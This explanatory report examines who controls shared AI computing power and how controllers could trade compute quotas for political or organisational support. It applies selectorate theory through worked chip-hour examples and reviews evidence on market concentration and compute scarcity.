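# Control over Shared Computing Power and Its Use to Reward Supporters

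## Shared computing power and who decides how it is used

Computing power, usually shortened to *compute*, is the capacity of computer chips to do the calculations that artificial intelligence (AI) depends on. The most advanced AI systems need so much of it that few organisations can own enough. Most rely on a pool that somebody else runs, such as a technology company's data centres, a rented cloud service or a national research cluster. A pool is *shared compute* when many people or organisations depend on it but do not individually control it. The *controller* is whoever decides who may use the pool, or who may buy chips at all. An *allocation* is the controller's decision about who gets how much compute, when and on what terms.

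Every pool has an intended purpose, such as academic research or a company's products. *Diversion* means allocating its compute to a different purpose. A controller might give chips to allies in return for their support, much as officeholders have rewarded loyal followers with jobs and contracts, a practice known as patronage. If AI becomes a major source of economic, political and military strength, patronage in compute could help a small group gain power that nobody else could take back.

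### Training, running and the reasons to pool

Most AI work runs on graphics processing units (GPUs), chips first designed for computer graphics. Vipra and Myers West (2023) explain in *Computational Power and AI* that GPUs suit this work because they perform many small calculations at the same time, and neural networks, the kind of software behind current AI, need many similar calculations that can run in parallel. Google designs its own alternative, the tensor processing unit (TPU). A large data centre houses thousands of these chips and supplies the electricity, cooling and fast connections that let them work as one machine.

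Developers use the chips to train AI models and to run them. A model is in essence a very large set of adjustable numbers. During training, it processes enormous amounts of data while software gradually changes the numbers to improve its predictions. Running the finished model, which specialists call inference, takes compute every time somebody asks it a question or gives it a task. One training run needs vastly more compute than one answer, but a popular model produces answers for hundreds of millions of people. Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, judged that running models already took up most AI compute. The balance differs between organisations. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, used about half of its compute for research and training in 2025 and the other half for running models, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the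 AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), which draws on a research group's estimates of who uses the world's AI chips.

A group needs chips to train a leading model and to run any model on a large scale, even one that is freely available. Whoever controls shared computing power can therefore influence both who builds leading models and who uses models on a large scale.

The most obvious reason to share computing power is cost. Sastry and colleagues calculated in early 2024 that renting enough cloud capacity for a training run of 10<sup>26</sup> operations, more than any publicly known model had used at the time, would cost at least $100 million. The chips in a training run also have to exchange data and work less efficiently when they are far apart, so the hardware ends up in a few large sites. Running such a site takes specialist knowledge that is hard for outsiders to acquire.

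An hour of chip time given to one user is unavailable to others, so a pool with more demand than capacity has to turn some users away. Owners face the same limit. In 2023, when the best GPUs were very scarce, Vipra and Myers West noted reports that Microsoft was rationing access to its own hardware.

### Four kinds of controller

Inside a technology company, the leadership divides the chips between research teams, products and outside customers. It can give a team enough capacity for a large training run, or too little to test its ideas. Google, the largest case, owns the equivalent of about 5 million Nvidia H100 chips, a common unit for comparing computing capacity, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). That capacity serves its AI laboratory (Google DeepMind), its search and advertising systems, and companies that rent from it. Epoch AI estimates that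 Google DeepMind was using the equivalent of 1 million to 2.5 million H100s at the end of 2025. When even the largest shares are this uncertain, outsiders could not detect a small diversion of capacity.

A cloud provider allocates compute to other organisations by contract. It can offer reserved capacity, early access to new chips or a lower price, and it can refuse, delay or charge more. SOMO's *The real winners of the AI Race* describes how Amazon, Google and Microsoft courted AI start-ups with discounted rates. Even the best-known developers depend on such contracts. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* reports that OpenAI rents mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave, and Anthropic mainly from Amazon and Google. Google therefore supplies a direct competitor of its own laboratory, and its leadership acts as both kinds of controller.

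A government can control chips it does not own by licensing their sale. It can approve a sale, attach conditions or forbid it, and the United States has done all of these with sales to China. Business Today's *Three affairs, one resignation* lists the main changes. Washington restricted sales of the top chips in October 2022. It banned sales of a weaker model, the H20, in April 2025, then allowed them in July in exchange for 15% of the revenue. In December 2025 President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the stronger H200 to "approved customers", with the government taking 25%. Approving customers one by one gives officials considerable discretion. They have less control after the sale, though, and smugglers get around the restrictions.

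The last kind of controller is a committee that runs a public cluster. It awards computing time to applicants, typically academics and small companies, and rejects or trims other requests. The United States, Britain and the European Union all fund public AI computing, and the American and British programmes explicitly aim to narrow the gap between industry and everyone else. A committee may still depend on a company for the machines. Vipra and Myers West point out that the original American plan would have amounted to one or a few contracts with the big cloud firms.

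### How concentrated control has become

*Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration* (Stead and Hobbs, 2026) reports that Nvidia made up 83% of the AI chip market by value in the first quarter of 2026, and that Amazon, Microsoft and Google control over two-thirds of the world's AI compute. Other writers are likely to repeat both figures. The Nvidia figure is plausible but needs care, and the claim about the other three companies is inaccurate as worded.

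The origin of the 83% is uncertain. A likely source is Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, a database that estimates quarterly spending on each type of chip, although its description of the data does not state that share. If the figure does come from there, it makes Nvidia look bigger than a count of computing capacity would, because the database values Nvidia's chips at the price customers pay but has valued Google's TPUs at what Google pays its suppliers. Nvidia's price includes a very large profit, with a gross margin of about 75% in its latest quarter, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (2026). Epoch estimates that TPUs made up roughly a fifth of the world's stock of AI compute at the end of 2025.

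*Nvidia's Trillion-Dollar Chip Market Has Friends and Foes Closing In* (Advisor Perspectives, August 2026) gives a more recent and higher estimate of Nvidia's share of the AI accelerator market, roughly 90%. The difference between 83% and 90% may come from different definitions of the market, so it is weak evidence that Nvidia's share grew.

Nvidia's share measures who makes the chips, but who owns them matters more for allocation. The claim about three companies resembles two published statistics that measure other things. The first is from Epoch AI, which wrote in its newsletter that five companies (Google, Microsoft, Meta, Amazon and Oracle) control about two-thirds of the world's compute. Its data page now puts their share at 71% at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. The second statistic covers Amazon, Microsoft and Google, but it counts revenue from cloud services of every kind.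 Computer Weekly's *Cloud revenues up 35% YoY in a hot market that’s accelerating* (2026) reports that the three took 67% of the public cloud market in the first quarter of 2026, and 63% of a broader market that includes private clouds. By the third quarter, their share of the broader market had fallen to 61%, according to TelecomTV's *AI drives cloud services sector growth to 55% in Q3* (2026).

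Epoch estimates that Amazon, Microsoft, Google, Meta and Oracle together own 71% of the world total. The first three can therefore hold more than two-thirds only if Meta and Oracle together own about 4% or less. Meta's main AI laboratory alone probably used about 5% in December 2025, presumably mostly on Meta's own chips. Meta also has chips that run its advertising, and Oracle's chips add to the two companies' combined share. By this rough calculation, Amazon, Microsoft and Google probably own somewhat less than two-thirds.

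Ownership may also be spreading a little. Tom's Hardware reports that the biggest cloud companies bought $60.1 billion of the $107.6 billion in data-centre products that Nvidia sold in the quarter to late October 2026. Sales to other buyers grew 195% over the year, compared with 71% for the biggest cloud companies.

These numbers seem to conflict with a February 2024 judgement by Sastry and colleagues that control over computation was "fairly widely distributed". They were writing about computation in general, though, and they estimated that data-centre AI chips made up less than one in 400,000 of all the chips produced in 2022. They also noted in a footnote that the supply chain for AI chips and large data centres was extremely concentrated. If applied to AI compute alone, their judgement would have overstated how widely control was distributed in 2024, and it would overstate it more now.

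Google, the largest owner, has about a quarter of the total computing power, so a developer refused by one cloud provider can approach another. A research team inside a company usually lacks that option because it has only one source of chips. Developers also lack it when a government refuses a licence, since the refusal binds every seller under its jurisdiction.

The same footnote says that compute providers did not seem to use their position for political or ideological purposes, "though perhaps they will in the future". Sastry and colleagues worried more about what would follow if governments, or bodies acting for them, took charge of allocation. They warn that central authority over large concentrations of compute would increase control over a resource of growing economic and political importance. Powerful actors, including corporations, might then try to use the state's authority for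 their own ends. They add that centralised power has in the past entrenched inequality, suppressed dissent and led to poor economic decisions, sometimes with catastrophic results. The warning is somewhat more credible because they also see real benefits in steering compute, for instance towards safety research or poorer countries. However, they base it on history and cite no case in which anyone allocated compute this way.

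### When an allocation is a reward for support

Because compute is scarce, whoever controls it cannot satisfy every user, and favouring one user over another does not by itself prove misuse. A company that moves chips from a failing product to a promising one is setting ordinary priorities. An executive who runs a private venture on the employer's cluster is misusing compute, but this is self-dealing because the executive is not trading it for anyone's support. A *reward for support* requires a second person, who receives compute in exchange for backing the controller politically, within an organisation or with money.

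An allocation counts as a reward for support only if it meets four conditions:

1. The controller had discretion, and could have decided otherwise without breaking a binding rule or formula.
2. A supporter of the controller benefited, whether directly or through an organisation that the supporter runs or owns.
3. The controller gave the benefit in exchange for support, past or promised.
4. The allocation departed from the purpose of the pool.

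Discretion and benefit are easier to establish than exchange, because there is evidence for them in rules, contracts and usage records. People rarely write down an exchange of compute for support, and a controller may favour an ally out of friendship or honest confidence in the ally's work. The evidence of exchange will usually be indirect, such as an allocation that closely follows a donation or a vote, compute that stops when the support stops, or equally qualified applicants who offered no support and got nothing.

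Purpose is also harder to judge for a company's chips than for a public cluster. A public cluster normally has a written mandate against which anyone can compare an award, but a company's chips exist to make money for its owners, and many decisions fit that description. With the cloud discounts for start-ups, for example, the provider has discretion, the start-up benefits, and the provider expects the start-up's business in return, which is a kind of financial support. But a commercial cloud exists to win customers, so the discount fails the fourth condition and is ordinary commercial practice. It could meet that condition if the provider's chief executive gave it to a board member's company to secure a vote.

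The test is strict and misses some conduct that deserves criticism. Suppose an official promises computing time to a loyal scientist whose project would have won on merit. The bargain is improper, but the test does not cover it because the pool still serves its purpose. The test also does not cover a controller who cuts off opponents, although fear of losing access may secure obedience as effectively as a gift.

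### From favours to extreme concentration of power

Most favours of this kind, even if proven, would amount to ordinary corruption. Extreme AI-driven power concentration has a much higher threshold. Stead and Hobbs define it as a situation in which AI enables one actor, or a small group, to gain enough power to severely disempower a majority of people, and the new order becomes so entrenched that nobody can meaningfully contest or reverse it. The power may be economic, political, military or control over what people know and believe. Every part of the definition must be met, so it excludes a company that dominates a market but could lose that position to a rival or through a court ruling, and a government that voters can still remove.

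Unequal access to chips is one of the routes that Stead and Hobbs describe, but their framework does not include using chips to buy loyalty. Part of it suggests that AI could give leaders less reason to reward supporters. Rulers have always needed generals, officials and other allies who could turn against them, and company heads have needed boards and senior executives. AI systems that carry out a leader's orders directly could reduce that need. Bought loyalty may therefore matter most while a leader is still gaining power and needs human help.

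Almost nobody has written about using compute to reward supporters. Stead and Hobbs remark that relatively few organisations work even on the broader risk of AI-driven power concentration. Sastry and colleagues discuss political abuse of compute allocation in a few paragraphs but do not explain who would trade what with whom. Studies of AI-enabled coups address part of the subject. The most developed theory of such trades is the selectorate model from political science, which predates the present AI industry and describes how leaders stay in office by rewarding the people whose support they need.

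## A model of how leaders buy loyalty

Selectorate theory is an attempt to explain why some leaders stay in power by governing well and others by paying off a few allies. In *Political Institutions, Policy Choice and the Survival of Leaders*, Bueno de Mesquita, Morrow and colleagues (2002) trace the difference to the sizes of two groups. The *selectorate* is everyone with some chance of being among the leader's essential supporters. The *winning coalition* is the part of the selectorate whose support the leader needs to stay in power. In a democracy, these are roughly the adult citizens and a majority of voters. In a one-party state, they might be the party's members and its central committee.

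A leader can reward supporters with *private goods*, which only members of the winning coalition receive, such as a monopoly or a bribe. She can also provide *public goods*, which benefit everyone, such as national security. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues illustrate the choice with a leader who has $1,000 to spend on a public good worth $20 to each person or to split among her supporters. If she needs ten supporters, she can give them $100 each, and they prefer the money. If she needs 100, they would get only $10 each, so they prefer the public good. With 50 supporters, each would get $20, so the two options are worth the same to them.

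The same article cites research by Robert Bates on farm policy in Africa, which somewhat resembles the allocation of scarce chips. Many governments bought all crops at a fixed price, usually below the world price, and then offered farmers cheap loans, fertiliser, seed and irrigation. A higher crop price would have helped every farmer, but subsidies let officials choose which farmers to help.

### The contest between leader and challenger

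The lecture slides *Institutions, Incentives, and Power* reduce selectorate theory to a single contest and a few lines of algebra. They are by Ethan Bueno de Mesquita, not Bruce Bueno de Mesquita, who helped originate the theory. Neither the slides nor the 2002 article mentions computing, so applying them to chips is an extrapolation.

The contest has an incumbent leader and one challenger. Whoever wins controls a budget of R. The selectorate has S members, and the leader needs the support of W of them. One public good is available. It costs p and is worth 1 to every person, in the same units as the budget. The contest has three steps:

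1. The leader announces whether she will provide the public good and how much she will give each member of her winning coalition. The total cannot exceed R.
2. The challenger makes the same kind of announcement, under the same limit.
3. Each member of the selectorate backs whoever offers that member more. The leader loses power if even one member of her coalition defects.

The winner keeps any money left over, called the leader's *rents*, so she has a reason to spend as little on support as she safely can.

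The leader's great advantage is that her supporters know they will stay in the coalition and receive what she announced if she wins. If the challenger wins, he forms a new coalition, and every member of the selectorate has the same chance, W/S, of joining it. He may promise a defector a place, but he cannot commit himself to keeping the promise. In the 2002 article, this uncertainty arises because every leader likes or trusts some people more than others, and nobody learns the challenger's preferences until he is in office. He needs defectors to win, but afterwards he can replace them with people he likes better.

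### The least a leader has to spend

The challenger gets nothing if he loses, so he promises his whole budget. If he spends it all on private goods, each member of his future coalition gets R/W. A member of the selectorate has only a W/S chance of being one of them, so the promise is worth:

(W/S) × (R/W) = R/S

If he provides the public good as well, R − p remains for private goods, and everyone gains 1 for certain:

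(W/S) × (R − p)/W + 1 = (R − p)/S + 1

The second offer is better when p is less than S, so the challenger provides the public good if it costs less than the number of people in the selectorate.

The leader makes a similar comparison without the discount. If she spends D in total, each supporter gets D/W from private goods alone, or (D − p)/W + 1 if she also provides the public good. The second amount is larger only when p is less than W. She therefore counts the benefit only to her coalition, while the challenger has to appeal to the whole selectorate.

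To survive, she has to make her supporters at least as well off as they would expect to be under the challenger. Setting the two offers equal gives her minimum spending:

- **If p is greater than S,** neither politician provides the public good. She needs D/W = R/S, so D = (W/S) × R.
- **If p is between W and S,** only the challenger would provide it. She needs D/W = (R − p)/S + 1, so D = (W/S) × (R − p) + W.
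- **If p is less than W,** both would provide it. She needs (D − p)/W + 1 = (R − p)/S + 1, so D = (W/S) × (R − p) + p.

Strictly, she adds a tiny amount to break the tie.

### An example in chip hours

Suppose one unit is 1,000 chip hours and a controller has 10,000 units to allocate, equivalent to about 1,140 chips running continuously for a year. The selectorate has 1,000 members, and a public good costs 200 units. The table shows the results for two winning coalition sizes, and then for a larger selectorate.

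| Winning coalition (W) | Selectorate (S) | Public good provided? | Leader spends | Value to each supporter | Leader keeps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1,000 | No | 540 | 10.8 | 9,460 |
| 400 | 1,000 | Yes | 4,120 | 10.8 | 5,880 |
| 50 | 5,000 | No | 148 | 2.96 | 9,852 |

With a coalition of 50, the challenger would provide the public good and divide the remaining 9,800 units equally, giving each member 196. But a supporter who defects has only a 5% chance of being one of the 50, so the promise of 196 is worth 9.8 to her. The public good adds 1, for a total of 10.8. The leader can match this by giving each of her supporters 10.8 units in private goods, or 540 in total. Providing the public good would use 200 units and let her cut those rewards by only 50 in total, so she does not provide it, even though it would be worth 1,000 units to the whole selectorate.

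With a coalition of 400, the public good still costs 200 units but replaces 400 units of private rewards, so the leader provides it. She also pays each supporter 9.8 units, which brings her total spending to 4,120. She keeps much less than before, and the 600 people outside her coalition receive a benefit for the first time, from the public good.

Supporters are no better off in the small coalition than in the large one, and all the savings go to the leader. A smaller coalition would give each member a larger share of the challenger's budget, but it would also make each supporter less likely to be included, and the two effects cancel out.

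In the last row, the leader still needs 50 supporters, but 5,000 people could take their places. A defector's chance of joining the new coalition falls to 1%, and the challenger's offer is worth only 2.96 units. The leader can therefore stay in power by giving away 148 units, less than 1.5% of the pool. Admitting more people to the selectorate, without raising the number whose support she needs, reduces how much she must give away. The slides' formulas imply that rents rise when the selectorate grows, so the closing summary, which lists them as falling, must contain a slip.

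In the remaining case, the public good is more expensive. If it cost 1,200 units and the selectorate had 1,000 members, even the challenger would not offer it, and a leader with a coalition of 50 would spend 500 units. The good could still be well worth having for a population of several thousand, most of whom have no say in who leads.

### Public goods made with compute

The most obvious public good that a controller could make with compute is an AI model that anyone can download. The 200 units would go toward training it. One person's use of the model doesn't reduce anyone else's, and the controller cannot limit the benefit to allies. Published research results could also qualify. Free computing time would not, because a chip hour given to one user is unavailable to others.

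An open model is an imperfect example of the theory's public good. The public good in the contest is worth 1 to everybody, but an open model is worth more to people who have the chips to run it on a large scale. A released model is also very hard to take back. In the contest, supporters receive the leader's public good only if she wins, but they keep a model they have already downloaded whoever wins. Having that model gives them no reason to prefer her, although the prospect of further releases might. A controller who wants to reward loyalty would do better to keep the model on her own servers, where she can withdraw access.

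### Tests on districts, volunteers and countries

Bueno de Mesquita and Smith, two of the theory's four originators, tested it on local spending in *Tanzania's Economic and Political Performance*, comparing 119 districts after the 2005 election. They measured the size of each district's winning coalition by the number of votes for the runner-up in the presidential election, since the ruling party needed only one more vote than that to win. The theory predicts that districts with small coalitions get more private goods and those with large coalitions get more public goods.

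The private goods in the study were vouchers for subsidised maize seed and spending on roads, which offers opportunities for graft. The public goods included clinics, household electricity and lower infant mortality. Seven of the eight outcomes, all but education spending, followed the prediction. A 10% larger coalition was associated with vouchers worth about 15% less. The ruling party's total vote, when tested in place of coalition size, was significantly related to only two of the eight outcomes. Poverty did not predict who got vouchers, although the programme's stated purpose was to help poor farmers.

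Of these findings, the voucher result comes closest to a controller diverting a shared resource, but the study cannot establish why officials chose as they did. Bueno de Mesquita and Smith had data only for the period after one election, so they could not control for what the districts already had. Districts with better services may have favoured the opposition for unrelated reasons. The runner-up's vote also measures how contested a district is, and a party might provide clinics there simply to win over undecided voters.

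A laboratory experiment avoids some of these problems because the researcher sets the rules. Bausch (2015), in *Coalition Formation and Selectorate Theory*, had groups play a game against each other. Each group's leader then divided the winnings within the group and stood for re-selection. Leaders who needed a large coalition relied heavily on public goods, while those who needed a small one were more likely to pay particular members.

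In the experiment, members who backed a small-coalition leader received more private goods in later rounds than members who did not. Backing a large-coalition leader brought no such benefit. Small-coalition leaders also kept more for themselves over time, which Bausch takes as a sign that they narrowed their coalitions once they were secure. These results are good evidence that selection rules alone can produce patronage, at least among volunteers playing for modest stakes, but weaker evidence about executives or ministers, who have careers and reputations to lose.

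Real leaders often drop the people who brought them to power, but the simple contest treats a place in the leader's coalition as safe. *Political Life Cycles*, by Melnick, Smith and Bueno de Mesquita (in print January 2026), adds this risk to the theory. A new leader does not yet know which supporters she likes and trusts, and she replaces the others as she gradually finds out. Supporters therefore worry about their places at first, and she has to reward them well. Those who survive the early changes can expect to stay, so they become more loyal and she can reward them less. Their loyalty also discourages uprisings, which gives her less reason to please the public.

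Melnick and colleagues tested these predictions on 165 countries from 1970 to 2019. They measured private goods by experts' ratings of public-sector corruption, and public goods by how equally political groups could use public services. They added freedom of assembly to these two measures to measure total rewards. As predicted, total rewards and public goods fell the longer a leader had been in office, and the balance shifted towards private goods.

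Tenure had a small effect. Between a leader's first and tenth years, total rewards fell by about 13% of a standard deviation, a common measure of how much a quantity varies. By comparison, doubling the coalition's size from 0.4 to 0.8, on a scale from 0 to 1, raised them by about one standard deviation. The tenure results are also somewhat fragile. When Melnick and colleagues compared each leader only with the same leader at other times, the effects on freedom of assembly and torture remained statistically significant, but the other policy effects did not. Leaders in the data lasted about four years on average, which makes effects hard to detect this way.

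### Disputes over the evidence and the theory

The first large set of tests had a serious statistical error. The originators' 2003 book, *The Logic of Political Survival*, reported that coalition size predicted a long list of policies better than democracy did. This comparison is difficult because democracies nearly always have large coalitions. *Democracy and the Logic of Political Survival* (Clarke and Stone 2008) put the correlation between the two measures at 0.8.

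To separate the effect of coalition size from that of democracy, the model's originators removed from their measure of democracy the part that overlapped with the sizes of the coalition and the selectorate, and controlled only for the remainder. This attributed all the overlap to coalition size. Clarke and Stone proved that the procedure gives the same estimate for coalition size as leaving democracy out of the analysis. They then redid the analysis with the original measure of democracy. Of 70 published coefficients, 28 were no longer statistically significant and 5 were significant in the opposite direction. In one of these reversals, larger coalitions were associated with lower government spending.

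The theory's originators conceded the error but defended the theory. In *Retesting Selectorate Theory* (2008), Morrow, Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues ran new tests that controlled properly for other elements of democracy. Coalition size had a significant effect in the predicted direction on 28 of 31 public and private goods. This restores much of the empirical support, though people with a stake in the theory ran these tests too. Of the Tanzanian, laboratory and cross-country studies, only Bausch's was done without any of the originators.

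Another criticism concerns the theory's logic, so better data would not resolve it. Arena and Nicoletti (2014) argue in *Selectorate theory, the democratic peace, and public goods provision* that the prediction that leaders with large coalitions will rely on public goods depends on a few peculiar modelling choices that the theory's core assumptions do not justify. Using simpler models, they find that such leaders may be more likely to provide *club goods*, which benefit everyone in a group but nobody outside it. They would still keep the theory's emphasis on the size of the winning coalition.

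The worked example has the same weakness. With a coalition of 400, the leader provides the public good because it is a cheap way to please its members. If she could provide it to them alone at the same cost, they would be just as satisfied and she would still spend 4,120 units. The contest gives her no reason to include the other 600 people. AI makes such exclusion easy, because a controller can train a model once and let only approved users log in. A controller who needs many supporters might therefore offer them a model that only they can use, instead of one open to everyone.

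Bausch's experiment, published a year later, is some evidence against Arena and Nicoletti's claim, because its large-coalition leaders did rely on public goods. But it tests the claim fairly only if those leaders could also have offered club goods. Melnick and colleagues extend selectorate theory without citing either critique. Arena and Nicoletti do not appear to dispute that a small coalition encourages private rewards, so for compute, that prediction is safer to rely on than the prediction that a large coalition leads to benefits for all.

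### How well the model fits a company or a compute pool

In Harvard Growth Lab's *Political Favoritism and Regime Stability*, a talk on the theory, the speaker says that it applies to all organisations, including corporations, where shareholders have a legal say in choosing leaders. That legal say may give them little influence, however. Bueno de Mesquita and Smith distinguish the *nominal selectorate*, everyone with a formal vote, from the *true selectorate*, the people with a prominent role in the choice. In a company, the true selectorate might be the board and a few large investors.

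It can be hard to tell who belongs to either group. *Power Tool or Dull Blade?*, a review of selectorate theory as applied to authoritarian governments, questions whether the theory's two key concepts are useful where formal rules for changing leaders are absent or do not matter. A technology company has formal rules, but its chief executive may also need engineers who have no vote. A public cluster is likely to have the opposite problem. If a ministry appoints the allocation committee, the scientists who apply for computing time are not in the selectorate, and favouring them does not help the committee's members keep their positions.

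The simple contest also fits compute poorly because it assumes that the budget, R, stays the same however the leader spends it. A company's compute depends on its revenue and on investors' confidence, so giving chips to loyal but mediocre teams could leave it with fewer chips later. The leader therefore loses more through patronage than the formulas imply, although the difference is smaller for a controller whose income needs few workers, as oil income does. A controller also can't save unused compute, because an idle chip hour is lost. The 9,460 units that the leader keeps in the first example are valuable to her only if she can sell them or use them, for instance on a favourite project.

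The 2002 article explicitly assumes that all members of the selectorate contribute equally to a coalition, which is doubtful for AI companies. Suppose one of the 50 supporters is a chief scientist or a major investor whom any leader would need. The challenger's promise to that person carries no discount, so it is worth the full 197 units, 196 in private goods and 1 from the public good. The leader has to match it, which raises her total spending from 540 to about 717 units, with more than a quarter going to that one supporter. If most supporters were this hard to replace, the leader would have to spend far more to keep their loyalty.

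The model's contest also has only one leader and one prize. In practice, a chief executive may share control of compute with a board, a cloud provider and a government that licenses chip sales. Her supporters can also leave for a competitor with its own chips. If a competitor offered each of the 50 supporters the equivalent of 20 units, she would have to give them 1,000 units in total to keep them, whatever the challenger promised. Her bargaining position is strongest when nobody else can offer comparable compute.

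Finally, the model has no courts, auditors or regulators. In practice, company directors have legal duties to the company and public programmes have written mandates, so a leader who trades compute for support could lose her position or face prosecution. Law can also help the challenger, because the leader's advantage depends on his inability to make binding promises. If he could sign enforceable contracts with the 50 people he wanted, he could offer them 200 units each, and she would need her entire budget of 10,000 to match him. Courts are unlikely to enforce a contract that openly buys votes, but an ordinary employment or cloud contract could guarantee a defector's compute without mentioning support.

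## What makes computing power useful as a reward

The form of a reward affects how long it keeps a supporter loyal, although the selectorate model treats all private goods alike, whether they are cash, ministries or chip hours. Someone who receives a large cash payment can save it and change sides next year. A minister loses the post on dismissal, but can use it until then to build a following. Computing power resembles a ministry when the recipient has a *quota*, a right to use somebody else's chips, and is closer to cash when the recipient owns the chips.

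| | Cash | Public office | Compute quota | Chips the recipient owns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Can the controller take it back? | Rarely | Yes, by dismissal | Yes, unless a contract prevents it | Only by seizing them |
| Can the recipient save it? | Yes | No | No | Yes, but they age |
| How finely can the controller adjust it? | To the cent | Hardly at all | To the chip hour | Chip by chip |
| Who wants it? | Almost everyone | People with political ambitions | People who can use AI | People who can use or resell chips |
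| Can outsiders see it? | Sometimes | Usually | Rarely | Sometimes |

Oil revenue has no column because it reaches supporters as cash, contracts or jobs. Its political importance comes from how a government earns it.

### How a quota ties the recipient to the controller

Excluding people from a data centre is easy, because it runs programs only for users with valid accounts. A controller can therefore reward one research team without helping the team next door. This strengthens her hold over supporters, although cash and jobs have the same advantage. She can also punish people by excluding them. In *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, Carvalho (2025) describes an extreme scenario in which powerful AI companies could harm firms they dislike by denying them access to critical applications.

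Computing hours given to one user are unavailable to everyone else, so favours create people with a grievance, which weakens the controller's position. In a busy pool, these are often colleagues who notice that their own jobs are waiting longer.

Because unused hours are lost, the controller can't build up a reserve in quiet years and use it when a challenger appears, as a ruler with a full treasury can. But her supporters can't save their hours either, so they depend on her again the next month. This probably helps a secure controller and hurts one who faces a sudden crisis. Supporters can get around the loss by using their quota to train a model, which they can keep if they can copy the files off the controller's machines.

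Software records the chip hours that each user consumes. A controller can therefore raise a supporter's quota by 5% after a helpful vote or trim it after a critical remark. She could not make such small adjustments if the reward were control of a ministry. This precision strengthens her hold over supporters, but the usage records could incriminate her if an auditor or court obtained them.

A quota differs from cash mainly because the person who grants it can withdraw it within minutes. This gives her continuing influence but makes her promises harder to believe. If she can cut off a supporter the day after a decisive vote, a cautious supporter will demand the reward in advance, or in a form she can't take back. A quota is therefore better suited to a long relationship than to buying a single vote.

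Contracts can limit this power. Elon Musk's company SpaceX rents chips to the AI developers Anthropic and Google under deals that, after an initial period, require only ninety days' notice to end, according to *Adding It Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026). Musk has said that either side can end such agreements (Sen, *Elon Musk's SpaceX Slashes Nvidia Blackwell GPU Rental Rates*). Anthropic reportedly chose not to renew its lease on about 50,000 chips. A five-year contract protects a customer much better, but a research team inside a company usually has no contract for its share.

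A supporter who owns chips can keep them after a quarrel with the controller, sell them or lend them to a challenger. The owner still depends on whoever provides the chips' electricity, cooling and building, and these providers can threaten to disconnect them. Even so, a controller who wants lasting loyalty should prefer to lend chips, and her supporters should prefer to own them.

Outsiders rarely see who receives computing power. Even in the commercial market, buyers and sellers negotiate rentals privately and seldom publish the terms, as Nishball, Cheang and Fong (2026) note in *Nvidia GPU Debt Backstop Unleashes the AI Project Trinity*. A company's internal allocations leave even less public evidence. This secrecy protects the controller from scandal, but it also makes her rewards less useful for recruiting, because people can't see her rewarding loyalty as they can when she makes a public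 appointment.

Finally, compute appeals to fewer people than money does. A general or a trade union leader may have no use for chip hours except to sell them. Some renters have divided up their clusters and sublet them, according to *The Great GPU Shortage*, an April 2026 report by SemiAnalysis, a firm that tracks chip prices. If a controller allows resale, a quota becomes almost as flexible as cash, and the recipient can save the proceeds. Forbidding it keeps recipients dependent on her, but then she can win over only people who want to use AI.

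### Why scarcity raises the value of a favour

A quota is most valuable as a favour when the recipient could not easily buy the same computing power elsewhere. According to SemiAnalysis, renting an Nvidia H100 chip on a one-year contract cost $1.70 an hour in October 2025 and $2.35 by March 2026. In October 2026 The Wall Street Journal, citing the same firm, reported that the price had risen 60% in a year (the article also appeared in Hindustan Times as *The desperate hunt for AI computing power is upending Silicon Valley*). If that rise began from $1.70, the market value of 1,000 chips for a year went from about $15 million to about $24 million. A controller who had promised those chips to an ally would have given a much larger reward without adding any hardware.

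When chips are scarce, a provider can do a customer a favour just by selling to it at full price. If anyone could get chips by paying the going rate, even a high one, the provider would have little power over customers beyond offering discounts. Shortages can arise because providers change their on-demand prices infrequently and in large steps. Nebius, a cloud company, raised its hourly H100 price from $3.85 to $4.50 on October 1, 2026, according to Asianet Newsable's *NBIS Stock Rallies As Neocloud Operator Hikes Prices*. When demand grows between price changes, capacity sells out and providers have to choose among customers who are all willing to pay. In early 2026, SemiAnalysis looked for as few as 64 chips of the H100 generation and found that half the providers it asked had none.

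A provider could also help an ally by easing contract terms, for example by waiving the deposit, without changing the price. Cloud providers now often want a commitment of several years and as much as 30% of the cost upfront, and they sometimes ask start-ups to find a guarantor, according to Hindustan Times. By July 2026, Nishball and colleagues knew of only a few specialist AI cloud companies that still offered one-year rentals, and some of these wanted full payment in advance.

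Short commitments are especially valuable. Cape Fear Advisors compared prices for AI data centre capacity, which is measured in megawatts of power supply. Customers who committed for three to six months paid about $40 million a year per megawatt, while those who committed for five years paid $9.7 million to $18.7 million. Some of the gap may reflect different chips and signing dates. If all of it came from contract length, an ally who got a short contract at the five-year price would save more than half.

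Investors already use access to chips to attract start-ups. Hindustan Times reports that the start-up investor Y Combinator launched a cluster for the companies it backs in July 2026, because one of them needed 120 chips for two months and could not find a suitable contract. This is ordinary commerce, meant to help those companies, but it shows that people with money may still need a well-connected ally to get compute.

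A scarcity of computing power strengthens a controller against outside competitors, but it helps her much less against a challenger inside her own organisation, who would take over the same pool and could promise supporters the same hours of computing time.

The shortage may be easing for some users. Contract prices for two newer Nvidia chips, the B300 and GB300, fell 10% in November 2026, according to IBTimes UK's *Actually Online Right Now*. Musk replied that prices were falling for clusters of fewer than about 5,000 chips but still rising for large clusters with fast connections. He has a commercial interest in saying this, but SpaceX reportedly cut its rates for smaller clusters by 20% to 35%. If the pattern lasts, small quotas will lose value as favours sooner than blocks large enough to train a leading model.

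### More compute, better answers

A larger quota can make the same AI model more capable, because the model can use the extra compute to reason longer before it answers, try a problem many times, or run as several copies that divide up a task.

Brown, Juravsky and colleagues measured the effect of repeated attempts in *Large Language Monkeys* (2024). They gave an openly available model a set of real software bugs to fix. It fixed 15.9% of them with one attempt at each. When it made 250 attempts at each bug, without retraining, at least one succeeded for 56% of them. The best single-attempt system at the time fixed 43%.

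Making 250 times as many attempts solved only about three and a half times as many problems. This gain depended on automatic tests that could identify a working fix. Without such tests, a user has to find the right answer among many wrong ones, and the usual ways of choosing, such as taking the most common answer, stopped improving after a few hundred attempts. Extra compute therefore helps most with work that a computer can check, such as programming and formal mathematics.

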